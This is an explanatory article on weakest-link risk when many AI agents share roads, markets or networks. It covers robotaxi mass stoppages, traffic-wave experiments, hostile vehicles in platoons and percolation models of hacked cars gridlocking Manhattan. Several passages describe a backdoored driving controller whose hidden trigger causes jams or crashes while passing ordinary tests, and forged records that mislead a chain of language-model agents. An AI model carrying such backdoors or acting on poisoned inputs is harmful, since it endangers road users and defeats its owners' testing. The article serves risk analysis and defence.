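# Weakest-link risk when many AI agents share one environment

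## What weakest-link risk means when many agents share an environment

Weakest-link risk is risk to a whole group that depends on the group's least robust member rather than its average one. Economists and security engineers have studied it for decades, mostly in people, alliances and computers. It now applies to AI systems too, because many of them act on their own in places that other people also use, such as when they drive on public roads, trade on exchanges or run errands on the internet. If one of them is badly built or an attacker takes it over, it may harm people who had no part in buying it or switching it on.

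On the evening of 31 March 2026, traffic police in Wuhan, China, began getting calls about driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the road. Between 80 and 100 cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had stopped on the city's ring roads and other main roads, according to the technology desk of the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技, 2026, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*). Traffic jammed behind them, and several drivers could not stop in time and hit the car in front. The taxis had lost contact with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed "minimal risk" response of stopping on the spot. One passenger sat on an elevated road for nearly two hours because neither the SOS button nor the phone in the back-seat screen brought help. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu records at least 100 stopped vehicles and no injuries reported by the police.

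Nobody attacked these cars. Stopping is a defensible response when one car can't work out how to proceed, except perhaps on a ring road. One stopped car would have been a nuisance, but these blocked the city because a single cause stopped all of them in the same hour. They shared the road with drivers who had never agreed to that risk.

An *agent* is a system that acts on its surroundings without step-by-step human direction, such as a robotaxi, a trading program, or a language model with tools that let it send messages or run code. A *shared environment* is the road, market or network through which agents with different owners affect one another. An *exploitable agent* is one that an attacker can make act harmfully. *Robustness* is how well an agent keeps behaving acceptably under attack or in unusual conditions. As far as anyone has reported, the Wuhan taxis were not exploitable that night,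 but they were not robust to one unusual condition, the loss of their link.

### Three routes from one agent to many people

The harm can spread by amplification, by contagion or through a common flaw. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation that gives the fullest account of the concern for AI, covers all three under various names. Distinguishing these routes matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

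In amplification, one agent does something wrong and the others, working normally, make it worse. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives an invented but plausible example of a manufacturer that runs four agents. The forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and takes 10,500 units for 105,000. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, paying extra for speed. The planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. Only the forecasting agent makes a mistake, but the other three spend most of the money by acting on it. This is a *cascade*, a chain in which one agent's failure causes failures or harmful reactions in others.

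Contagion is a cascade in which the compromise itself gets copied. The standard case is the computer worm, where each infected machine infects others. Switching off the first bad agent removes the source of the trouble under amplification, even if much of the damage remains, but under contagion it may achieve nothing because the copies no longer need the original. How far the copies spread depends a great deal on which agents are in contact. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of work on language-model agents, treats network structure, message-routing rules and memory sharing as much of the reason why some compromises stay local and others become systemic. Shared memory is a particular problem because poisoned notes can outlast the agent that wrote them.

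Agents that share a flaw can fail together without anything passing between them, because one cause triggers the flaw in all of them, as in Wuhan. Reid and colleagues give the example of a bank with five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from the same model. A new scheme uses phrasing that the model misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement looks like confirmation that there is none. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of dependence to be common, because the most capable models cost so much to build that many agents will run on a few of them.

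Real events mix these routes. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) distinguishes between misbehaviour that passes from agent to agent and misbehaviour that agents pick up from something they all use, such as a company's code repository or a popular website. The second kind works more like a common flaw, because the agents share a susceptibility that something in the environment triggers. From outside it looks like contagion, since the agents go wrong one after another.

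### The minimum, the sum and the maximum

Whether one weak agent matters depends on how the agents' separate safety efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the basic cases for public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whoever paid for them. The common result may depend on the *sum* of the individual efforts, on the *minimum* (the weakest link) or on the *maximum* (the best shot). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three cases to computer systems and illustrates them with a city wall. If all the builders add to the strength of one wall, their efforts sum. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the minimum. If there are several walls, one behind another, it depends only on the highest.

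Varian's question was who then does the work. The people in his model are programmers and system administrators; for present purposes, think of the owners of agents. Owner $i$ puts in effort $x_i$ at a cost of $c_i$ per unit, and gains $v_i$ if the system works. The system works with probability $P(F)$, where $F$ is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts, and further effort brings diminishing returns. Each owner maximises

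$$v_i\,P(F(x_1,x_2)) - c_i x_i .$$

Suppose, for example, that $P(F) = 1 - e^{-F}$ and that both owners value a working system at $v = 1$, but each unit of effort costs Ann $c = 0.01$ and Bob $c = 0.2$. An owner acting alone adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. The resulting reliability is $1 - c/v$, which is 99% for Ann and 80% for Bob.

If reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, Ann builds the system up to 99% and Bob does nothing, which is unfair, but the system works. If it depends on the lower of the two efforts, Bob stops at 80%, and Ann stops there too because anything she adds above his level is wasted. So the owner with the best ratio of benefit to cost determines reliability under the sum, and the owner with the worst ratio determines it under the minimum. Without an agreement, 80% is the best they can reach, and any lower level at which they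 match each other, down to zero, is also stable because neither gains by moving alone. If they could agree on the level that maximised their joint benefit, they would choose about 90%. They would not go up to 99% because, under the minimum rule, both of them have to put in effort for every extra point of reliability.

In Varian's model, when owners differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a system that depends on the sum of their efforts more reliable. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the worst of a thousand owners is usually worse than the worst of ten. When all the owners are identical, adding more does not change a weakest-link system's reliability, so a larger number of owners does harm only by widening the differences among them.

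The model is too kind to the AI case in one respect. Ann and Bob both lose when their system fails. The owner of an agent on a public network may lose almost nothing when it harms strangers, which makes $v$ tiny and the chosen effort tiny with it. The obvious remedy is to make owners pay, but Varian found that strict liability, under which whoever caused the failure pays however careful they were, does not in general produce the right effort in the weakest-link case. A party who expects full compensation has no reason to take care, and one careless party is enough to bring the minimum down. A negligence rule does better. It fixes a standard of due care and charges only those who fall below it, which also gives everyone the same level to aim at. (The theory of interdependent security, which concerns owners whose precautions lose value when others take none, bears on the same choice of rule.)

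Within a single system, AI agents can come close to combining like a minimum, with the whole about as safe as its weakest member. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested a strong model on 180 questions, using a store of files that contained forged records. With one type of forgery, the model gave the forger's answer once when it read the files itself and 20 times when it had to rely on a cheaper model's reading. The cheaper model alone gave the forger's answer 22 times, so the combined system was nearly as weak as its weaker part. With a more elaborate forgery, the figures were 1, 75 and 136, which put the combined system roughly halfway between its parts. These agents also worked in a chain for one user, and only the weak one saw the evidence. A minimum is most to be expected in that arrangement, which strangers' cars sharing a road do not have.

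### Thresholds, and what the 63% means

Most environments can lose an agent or two; a city, for example, copes with one stalled taxi. But many have a *threshold*, a number $k$ of failed agents above which the whole stops working. Thresholds sit between the minimum and the sum. Failures add up, as in the sum, with little apparent effect at first, until one more stops the system as abruptly as a single failure does under the minimum. If one failure is already too many, the threshold case is the weakest-link case. Hammond and colleagues discuss such jumps as phase transitions, in which a small or gradual change causes a sudden shift in the behaviour of the whole network.

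The threshold decides how alarming the best-known piece of arithmetic on this subject should be. Take 1,000 agents, and suppose that each has a 0.1% chance of being exploitable, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 37%. So the chance that at least one is exploitable is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\% .$$

A one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe is low for a single agent, but among 1,000 independent agents it gives a 63% chance that at least one is unsafe. Reducing that 63% to 1% would require each agent's chance to be about one in 100,000. This would be hard to verify by sampling, because an inspector would have to examine about 300,000 agents and find none unsafe to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

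But 63% is only the chance that at least one agent is exploitable. To cause a disaster, an attacker must also find that agent, and compromising it must be enough. The table shows how quickly the probability falls if an attack needs more than one exploitable agent. The right-hand column instead assumes that all 1,000 agents run the same software, which has a 0.1% chance of having an exploitable flaw, so either all of them are exploitable or none are.

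| Exploitable agents needed for wide harm | Chance with 1,000 independent agents | Chance with 1,000 agents on the same software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | practically nil | 0.1% |

Both columns have an average of one exploitable agent, but the exploitable agents cluster differently. If a single bad agent can do wide harm, the uniform population is much safer, contrary to what talk of "monoculture" suggests. If wide harm takes six or more bad agents, the uniform population is more dangerous, and if it takes ten, several thousand times more dangerous. Real populations share some software but not all, so they lie somewhere between the columns, and the effect of variety depends on where they lie.

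The same arithmetic applies to accidents if "exploitable" is replaced with "failing at the same time". This usually makes the independent column look even better, because unrelated breakdowns rarely coincide.

Amplification and contagion can make one bad agent enough to cause harm even when the threshold is ten. If that agent can copy its compromise to nine others, or provoke nine sound ones into harmful reactions, the top row of the table applies.

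### Why tests of single agents cannot settle it

A test of one agent can, at best, estimate the 0.1%. It can't measure the threshold, which is a property of the road or the market. It also can't show whether a thousand agents would fail together, or how other people's agents would react to a failure. As Reid and colleagues write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They were writing about agents inside one organisation, where somebody controls how all of them are set up, but nobody has that control on a public road.

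A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how this can happen with no attacker and no defective agent. They trained one copy of a language model, GPT-3.5, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They then paired the two in simulated traffic scenes. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 scenes, while the trained copies failed in 31. Each trained model might well pass a test on its own country's rule, but the training that would help it pass made the pair fail. The models are old, and Hammond and colleagues expect such misunderstandings to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, though less so when agents must decide in a split second.

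Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that, to their knowledge, developers ran security tests only on individual systems. The gap has narrowed slightly since then. In August 2026 Anderson, who works for the same foundation, looked for multi-agent tests in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. Apart from some basic ones in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, he found only Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Such a simulation can show how an agent treats its rivals, but not how many failed agents a real market can withstand.

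## How one car can disturb or steady the traffic behind it

Road traffic is one of the few shared environments where researchers have measured how far the effects of one participant's behaviour spread. Each driver responds mainly to the car directly ahead, so the effects pass from car to car along a line that cameras can film. The first experiments used only human drivers, none of whom was trying to disrupt traffic, and showed that dense traffic can jam even when nobody drives badly.

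### The ring-road experiments

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues reported an experiment in which 22 people drove around a 230-metre circular track with no junctions, lights or narrow stretches. The cars started evenly spaced, and the researchers asked the drivers to hold a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first. Then the small changes of speed that any driver makes to keep a comfortable distance added up until some cars briefly stopped. The cluster of stopped cars moved backwards around the track at the speed of a motorway jam. Sugiyama's team took this as evidence that a bottleneck, such as a closed lane, only triggers a jam, and that the underlying cause is density. Above a critical number of cars per kilometre, smooth flow is unstable and even a tiny fluctuation grows.

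Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment with one car that could control its own speed while a person steered. Their ring was 260 metres around, to suit larger American vehicles, and held 21 cars in two runs and 22 in a third. The researchers told the other drivers to drive as they would in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that none of them would smooth the traffic on purpose. Once a stop-and-go wave had formed, the researchers switched on the car's speed controller.

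The program controlling the car was simple and used no machine learning. It aimed for the average speed of the traffic and slowed only when the car ahead came too close. Driving this way lets a gap open when the car ahead speeds up and uses up the gap when that car brakes, so much less of the stopping and starting reaches the drivers behind. In run A, an observer supplied the target speed. In run B, a trained human driver did the same job without automation. In run C, the program calculated the average from its own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap.

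| Change from the wave to the best period of control | A: program, target set from outside | B: trained human driver | C: program on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (standard deviation) | −81% | −50% | −55% |
| Hard braking per kilometre | −99% | −76% | −74% |
| Fuel per kilometre | −43% | −22% | −28% |
| Cars passing per hour | +14% | +10% | −2.5% |

In run A, hard braking fell from 8.6 events per car per kilometre to 0.12, and fuel use from 24.6 litres per 100 km to 14.1. These figures somewhat overstate the controllers' benefit, because they come from the best stretch of runs that lasted ten minutes at most. But the human driver's result suggests that the benefit comes from the style of driving, whether a person or a controller is driving.

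The same runs show how easily the benefit shrinks or disappears. The best target speed in run A was 7.5 metres per second. When the researchers raised it by 7%, to 8, the car kept catching up with its leader and having to slow down. The wave returned and hard braking rose about twentyfold, although traffic was still smoother than with no control. In run B, when the trained driver went back to driving like everyone else, fuel use and braking returned almost exactly to their old levels, because the other drivers were as unstable as before and that one car had been keeping them steady.

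### String stability

Engineers call a line of vehicles *string stable* if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. Suppose that the first driver briefly slows by 1 km/h. The second driver notices a moment late, by which time the gap has shortened, and has to slow by a little more than 1 km/h to restore it. The third driver then faces a slightly larger disturbance than the second did, and overcorrects in turn. If every driver multiplies the disturbance by the same factor $g$, a disturbance that starts at size $a_0$ has, after $n$ cars, the size

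$$a_n = g^n a_0 .$$

With 5% growth per car ($g = 1.05$), the 1 km/h dip becomes 2.7 km/h after 20 cars and 11.5 km/h after 50. In traffic moving at 60 km/h, the 84th car would have to stop. With 5% damping ($g = 0.95$), about 36% of the dip is left after 20 cars and 8% after 50. The two cases differ by ten percentage points in each driver's reaction, which would be hard to notice from inside any one car.

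Since the factors multiply, good drivers can make up for a bad one. If one car doubles every disturbance and each of the 20 cars behind it damps the disturbance by 5%, the last car passes on 72% of the original. A line of cars is therefore closer to Varian's sum than to his weakest link, because the logarithms of the factors add. But the driver directly behind the bad car still gets the doubled disturbance, however well the cars farther back damp it.

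The same calculation shows roughly how much a steadying car has to do. To cancel the effect of 20 drivers who each amplify a disturbance by 5%, it must remove at least 62% of the disturbance that reaches it. For 50 such drivers, it must remove 91%. Even if it removed the whole disturbance, the drivers behind it would soon introduce new fluctuations, which would grow in the same way.

A real car's factor depends on how quickly the disturbance varies, so the same car may damp a quick jitter and amplify a slow surge. The formula holds only for small disturbances, and it describes only how a car passes on a disturbance from the vehicle ahead. A hostile or faulty car can also create disturbances, even as severe as an emergency stop on a clear road, and how far they spread depends on the vehicles behind it.

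### One hostile car

Following vehicles are least able to absorb a disturbance in a *platoon*, a group of automated vehicles that follow one another at very short distances under shared control rules. In 2015 the engineers Dadras, Gerdes and Sharma showed mathematically that an attacker who controls one vehicle can make the platoon oscillate more and more widely until vehicles crash, much as someone builds up a swing by pushing in time with it. They assumed the attacker had full control of the vehicle, including its movements and the settings for how strongly it reacts to its neighbours. The attack can work from any position in the platoon.

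String stability did not guarantee safety in their analysis, and neither did ordinary stability, which means that a vehicle settles down over time after a disturbance. A platoon checked for only one of the two is therefore still open to attack. This case is much closer to a true weakest link than the ring road was. One compromised vehicle is enough to cause a crash, because the others respond to it predictably and have little room to recover. But the platoon's length limits the damage, apart from any effect of the crash on surrounding traffic.

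Cryptographic signatures can stop an outsider from sending messages to a platoon, but they can't stop a member with valid credentials from reporting a false speed. In 2022 the best software for spotting such false reports still failed completely while a platoon was manoeuvring. A more modest aim is to limit the harm an attack causes. Al-Hashimi, Oza and colleagues tested a countermeasure on physical hardware, and the vehicles slowed down gradually without colliding. If this works at full scale, an attack meant to cause a crash would only cause a delay.

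An attack can also be built into the car's controller. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) studied a controller that had learned by trial and error to remove waves from simulated one-lane and two-lane circuits. They gave it a *backdoor*, a harmful response that occurs only after a specific trigger, here a combination of the speeds and positions of nearby cars. One version made the automated car speed up and slow down to create a jam. Another made it hit the vehicle in front, whose driver could then make an insurance claim. Without the trigger, the altered controller's performance score was at most 1% lower, so an owner who tested it in ordinary traffic would probably find nothing wrong.

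Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has access to the real training data, alters the model before its user receives it, and then drives near the target car to produce the trigger. Security rules for vehicle software can make the tampering harder. The need for a malicious driver near each automated car also limits how far the attack can spread. A driver already in front of the target could start a wave just by braking.

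The backdoor mainly gives the attacker deniability. The car that visibly misbehaves belongs to somebody else, and the wave travels away from the culprit, which makes its source hard to trace. If thousands of cars ran the same altered model, they would also share the same flaw. An innocent driver might set it off, because Wang and colleagues chose triggers that resemble real traffic to hide them among genuine data. More complex traffic would not necessarily protect anyone, because by their analysis it requires the honest designer to use more data, while the attacker's triggers need no more than before.

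### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities and industry partners ran the largest open-road test of cars meant to steady traffic, putting 100 of them into the morning rush near Nashville, Tennessee. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the project's overview, describes a two-layer system in which a central "speed planner" sent target speeds over the mobile phone network and a controller in each car adjusted the car's cruise control. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* explains that the fleet used several control algorithms. Hired drivers sat at the wheel throughout.

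One car in this test can be compared directly with the ring. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used roadside cameras that tracked all the traffic to follow a single Toyota through one wave, in one of the highway's four lanes. Speed variance, which measures how unevenly the cars were moving, was 52% lower among the cars up to 400 metres behind the Toyota than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead, which it could not affect.

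| Cars behind the Toyota, up to a distance of | Speed variance compared with the cars up to 1,400 m ahead |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

Each row includes all the cars up to that distance, so for the last figure to be positive, the cars at the far end must have been moving much more unevenly than those ahead of the Toyota. The paper's introduction gives the halving for 1.4 km behind the car, but its table contradicts this. The waves began to return after about 600 metres, as expected if human drivers keep adding fluctuations. This is one car and one wave, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, a lane without an automated car showed stop-and-go waves along the same whole stretch.

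The evidence for the fleet as a whole is weaker. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page states that the test demonstrated smoothing with automated cars at about 5% of traffic, while Hayat and colleagues give an expected share of only 1 to 3%. The engineers who developed the learned controller, which ran on most of the cars, called their finding of smoother traffic preliminary and warned that further analysis might change it. In one of their simulations, based on real congestion from the same highway, automating 4% of the cars raised fuel economy by 9%, which means about 8% less fuel. On the ring, automating one car in 21 had saved up to 43%, so a similar share of automated cars had about a fifth of that effect in traffic more like a highway's.

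The system for steadying traffic also went wrong several times that week. On the first day, the learned controller set its target speed to 59 miles per hour when a car was at a full stop. On Wednesday the speed planner's server was offline for about ten minutes, and on Thursday, with more than 80 automated cars in use, it responded slowly or not at all. Like the lost link in Wuhan, the server problems affected many cars at once, but these cars had people at the wheel. The Toyota's controller also had a local mode that used only the car's own sensors when no information arrived from outside.

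Even the local mode had a weakness, because the radar could lose sight of the car ahead. If the controller then assumed that this car was still moving at its last known speed, but traffic had sped up, the Toyota would drive too slowly and fall further behind. Once the car ahead was out of radar range, the controller would have no way to detect the error, and the Toyota could obstruct the traffic behind it. Hayat and colleagues prevented this by having the controller gradually raise its estimate of the gap until the signal returned.

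A well-designed controller can also do harm in the wrong conditions. In the CIRCLES simulations, the version designed for slow traffic reduced average speed by more than a quarter when 4% of cars used it on a free-flowing road, so the team used it only below 60 miles per hour.

### How much carries over to open roads

The ring is artificial because a wave that gets past the automated car comes round and meets it again, whereas a car on a highway meets each wave once. The speeds are also low, below about 12 metres per second (43 km/h). To study higher speeds, Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) use a "virtual ring" on a straight road. The last car in a line, driven by a human, transmits its movements to an automated car at the front, which reacts as if the last car were ahead of it. They use this set-up to study *bistability* at highway speeds, in which the same traffic can settle either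 into smooth flow or into a jam. Bistable traffic may absorb a small disturbance but jam after a large one, which matters for attacks because a hostile driver can choose to cause a large one.

Lane changes make the outcome harder to predict. Stern and colleagues point out that a lane change can start a wave, but it also opens a gap in the lane the car has left, which helps to absorb a wave there. A steadying car that leaves too long a gap encourages other drivers to cut in, and on Interstate 24 a close cut-in could switch off the Toyota's controller. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) analyses a single lane and leaves overtaking to future work, although it suggests that drivers will have less reason to pass an automated car that takes account of the traffic behind it. Learned controllers have a further problem because a real car may be heavier than the simulated one, or its tyres may grip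 less. For this reason, *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) varies such properties in its tests of a wave-damping controller.

Alert drivers should weaken attacks as well as ordinary waves. The drivers on Stern's ring were told to close every gap, which made them worse at absorbing disturbances than patient drivers would be. The trained driver in run B halved the spread of speeds using only a speedometer and a target. A few drivers like that behind a hostile car, leaving room and slowing early, could stop much of the disturbance it causes from spreading further back. Cars in a tight platoon have no such room, so I-24 offers little reassurance about them.

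In ordinary traffic, a single car that merely drives badly probably has limited power. On a quiet road its disturbance dies out, and on a very crowded one waves form anyway, as they did for Sugiyama's 22 cooperative drivers. A hostile car can do the most harm when the road is full enough to jam but still flowing. In run C, for example, the wave raised fuel use by 64% and cut the number of cars passing per hour by 19%, compared with the calmer minutes before it. Hard braking also risks collisions. Traffic can recover from a wave while every car keeps moving, but it recovers less easily when a car stops for good and blocks the lane.

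## How many disabled cars block a city

Drivers can usually steer around one stopped car. If many cars stop at once, some will stand side by side and block a street, and if enough streets are blocked, nobody can drive from one part of the city to another. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how many internet-connected cars hackers would have to disable to cause this. Nearly all the cars they considered had human drivers. No such attack is known to have happened, but robotaxis have since stopped in large numbers by accident, in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. Both stoppages caused harm, though they involved far fewer cars than the calculation requires.

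### When stopped cars close a street

In the model, hacked cars stop where they are and other drivers try to get around them. Vivek and colleagues did not specify how the cars were hacked, because several kinds of attack could stop them. One kind works without control of the steering or brakes, because security software that detects a possible intrusion may put the car into a "safe mode" and stop it. This reduces the risk of a crash but makes a traffic jam more likely.

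The first simulations covered a straight three-lane road with 1 to 150 cars per kilometre in each lane and anywhere from none to all of them hacked. Once the hacked cars stopped, traffic either kept moving at a much lower rate, around 400 cars per lane per hour, or stopped completely, with almost nothing in between. About 85% of the runs ended in a complete stop, but this is not a forecast, since in many runs the attackers had disabled most of the cars. More usefully, the result depended on the number of stopped cars per kilometre and hardly at all on how many other cars were using the road. Ordinary congestion, by contrast, builds up behind an obstacle as more cars arrive, so it gets worse faster on a busy road.

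Vivek and colleagues concluded that the road was closing by *percolation*, a term from the physics of liquids seeping through porous material. It refers to the point at which randomly scattered pieces form a chain from one side to the other. Here, the pieces are stopped cars, and the chain runs from kerb to kerb.

The chance of such a chain is easiest to calculate for a two-lane road of length $L$ with one stopped car at a random place in each lane. The two cars block the road if they are less than a distance $s$ apart, which is too close for a third car to weave between them. Vivek and colleagues put $s$ at 14 metres from centre to centre, twice the 7 metres that a car and its gap take up in dense traffic. On a 1 km road, the second car blocks the way if it is within 14 metres of the first in either direction. That is 28 metres out of 1,000, so the chance is about 2.8%. The exact value,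 which allows for cars near the ends of the road, is $\frac{s}{L}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)$.

With six stopped cars in each lane there are 36 such pairs, and any one of them is enough. A road with $\ell$ lanes needs a chain of $\ell$ cars in which every neighbouring pair is close enough. If $\rho$ is the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, the chance that at least one chain closes the road is

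$$P = 1-\left[1-\left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\right]^{(L\rho)^{\ell}} .$$

For a road 1 km long, this gives:

| Stopped cars per km per lane | Chance of a blocked road, two lanes | Chance of a blocked road, three lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 12 | 98% | 74% |

Six stopped cars per kilometre per lane is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic. The chance of a blockage rises so quickly because the number of pairs of stopped cars grows with the square of the number stopped, and on a three-lane road the number of possible chains grows with the cube. An extra lane helps a lot when few cars have stopped, but much less when many have.

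The formula assumes the pairs are independent, which is not quite true because one car belongs to several pairs. It still matched the simulations very closely. It also matched when Vivek and colleagues randomly "disabled" some cars in real traffic, using positions from trajectories recorded for the US Department of Transportation.

### From one street to Manhattan

Vivek and colleagues took a map of Manhattan, set a density of stopped cars, and closed each street at random with the probability that the formula gives for its length and number of lanes. They then checked which junctions could still reach one another. Below about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small pockets were cut off. Near 13, the main network broke into pieces of similar size, and above 20 almost every street was closed. Nearly every junction could still reach a hospital or fire station below 10, but at 30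 only the junctions where one stood had access.

The city stays connected at 6 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, even though a two-lane road 1 km long is more likely than not to be blocked at that density, because city blocks are short. On a 100-metre block, the same formula gives a 10% chance of closure at 6 and about 40% at 13, and drivers can turn off before a closed block. The mathematician Harry Kesten proved in 1980 that an endless square grid stays connected only while more than half of its segments are open. Manhattan isn't endless or perfectly square, but it becomes disconnected at roughly the point expected for a grid.

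Who made the cars matters to an attacker or a regulator. In New York State, Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for about 10% of registered vehicles. Vivek and colleagues calculated that if hackers stopped every car from one of these makers at rush hour, the chance of city-wide disruption would be above 40%. With two makers, it would be above 95%. The calculation assumes that every car of a given make is connected and that one intrusion reaches them all. That was not true in 2019 and is still not true of older cars, but the calculation is useful as an illustration of a shared flaw.

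Accounts of this work say that it would take 10%, 20% or 30% of cars to paralyse Manhattan. The percentages differ because they are shares of different totals. Vivek and colleagues equate the threshold of 13 with 10% of all the cars that would fit on the streets, or 30% of the cars present in intermediate traffic. The 20% comes from Georgia Tech's press release on the work, *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), and refers to cars on the road at rush hour. The news site StateScoop reports that stopping 20% would mean stopping about 2,500 cars at 3 a.m., or one per kilometre, but 50,000 at rush hour. If "one per kilometre" means one in each lane, the rush-hour figure is 20 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, which is consistent with the other figures.

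| Share stopped | Share of which cars | Stopped cars per km per lane | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all that would fit on the streets | about 13 | the network fragments |
| 30% | those present in intermediate traffic | about 13 | the network fragments |
| 20% | those present at rush hour | about 20 | almost every street closes |
| 10% | those present at rush hour | about 10 | emergency vehicles lose time citywide |
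| 20% | those present in intermediate traffic | about 9 | emergency vehicles lose time citywide |
| 20% | those present at 3 a.m. | about 1 | scattered jams |

By the same conversion, the threshold is above 30,000 cars. StateScoop describes the 20% as a share of connected vehicles, but Georgia Tech explicitly says it means all cars. If 40% of cars were connected, attackers would have to stop half of the connected ones.

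### How far to trust the threshold

Fewer than thirteen cars per kilometre per lane may be enough to block a city, because the city calculation counts only the streets closed in the first moments after an attack. Drivers who can't get through then queue back across junctions and block streets that had no stopped cars in them. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues later simulated this in *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*. They found that blockages spread to neighbouring streets soon after the attack and that, given enough time, even a low share of hacked cars caused gridlock. Every street in the simulation had a single lane, which one stopped car blocks completely, so the simulation probably underestimates how many cars it would take to block a city of wide avenues.

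The original model also underestimates how many junctions would be blocked. It leaves out disabled cars that stop inside junctions because Vivek and colleagues estimated that these would block only about one junction in all of Manhattan. They got that estimate by calculating how much an extra 20 metres of road raises the chance of a blockage, but they used a 1 km road that was almost certain to be blocked already. On a 100-metre block, the same calculation gives an increase of about six percentage points, which would mean hundreds of blocked junctions out of some 10,000.

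On one-lane streets the formula errs in the opposite direction. It treats every such street as blocked once there are any stopped cars in the city, even if most of these streets have none. This matters less at 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, because about three in four 100-metre one-lane blocks would have at least one. The errors don't cancel exactly, so 13 is better read as "between several and twenty".

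The curve remains steep despite all of this, and Vivek and colleagues therefore propose *compartmentalisation*, dividing the cars into groups so that one intrusion reaches only one group. If 20 separate networks each served 5% of a city's connected cars, the chance of fragmentation after a break-in to any one of them would be below 10%. This works so well because blocking a two-lane street takes a pair of stopped cars, one in each lane. Reducing the number of stopped cars from 20 to 5 per kilometre per lane reduces the number of blockages to a sixteenth, from one about every 90 metres to one every 1.4 km.

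But 5 per kilometre per lane is also roughly where Vivek and colleagues place the start of disruptive jams, so a successful attack on one compartment would still disrupt traffic. If all 20 networks run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can use it 20 times. Preventing this requires varied suppliers as well as divided networks. Georgia Tech also suggests that cars next to each other should not be hackable at the same time. This would address the cause of the blockage, since only neighbours can form a chain, but cars change neighbours every few seconds and it's hard to see how anyone would arrange it.

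### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

New York's records showed at most about 30 simultaneous traffic accidents, so in 2019 Vivek and colleagues had no real mass stoppage to compare their model with. The first stoppage resembling the model came when a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the area. In answers to a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) stated that 829 of its driverless taxis operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m.

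The cars had no fault in the usual sense. Waymo programs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. In some cases, a car must get confirmation from a person in the company's remote assistance centre before it goes, and it waits until somebody answers. This worked well enough during the first hours of the blackout. At about 5 p.m. requests began to come in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood at dark junctions while their requests queued. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

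A small rise in demand can overwhelm a queue like this. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. Waits stay short at 9 requests a minute, but at 12 the backlog grows by two every minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait six minutes. If requests then fall back to 9 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another hour. Meanwhile, the waiting cars hold up traffic, which creates more of the unusual situations in which cars ask for help. Suspending the service doesn't empty the queue either, since cars on their way to a depot may still have to cross dark junctions.

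Waymo had begun calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because its depots had also lost power. The same power cut had therefore turned off the traffic lights, multiplied the calls for help and made it harder for the company to get its cars off the road.

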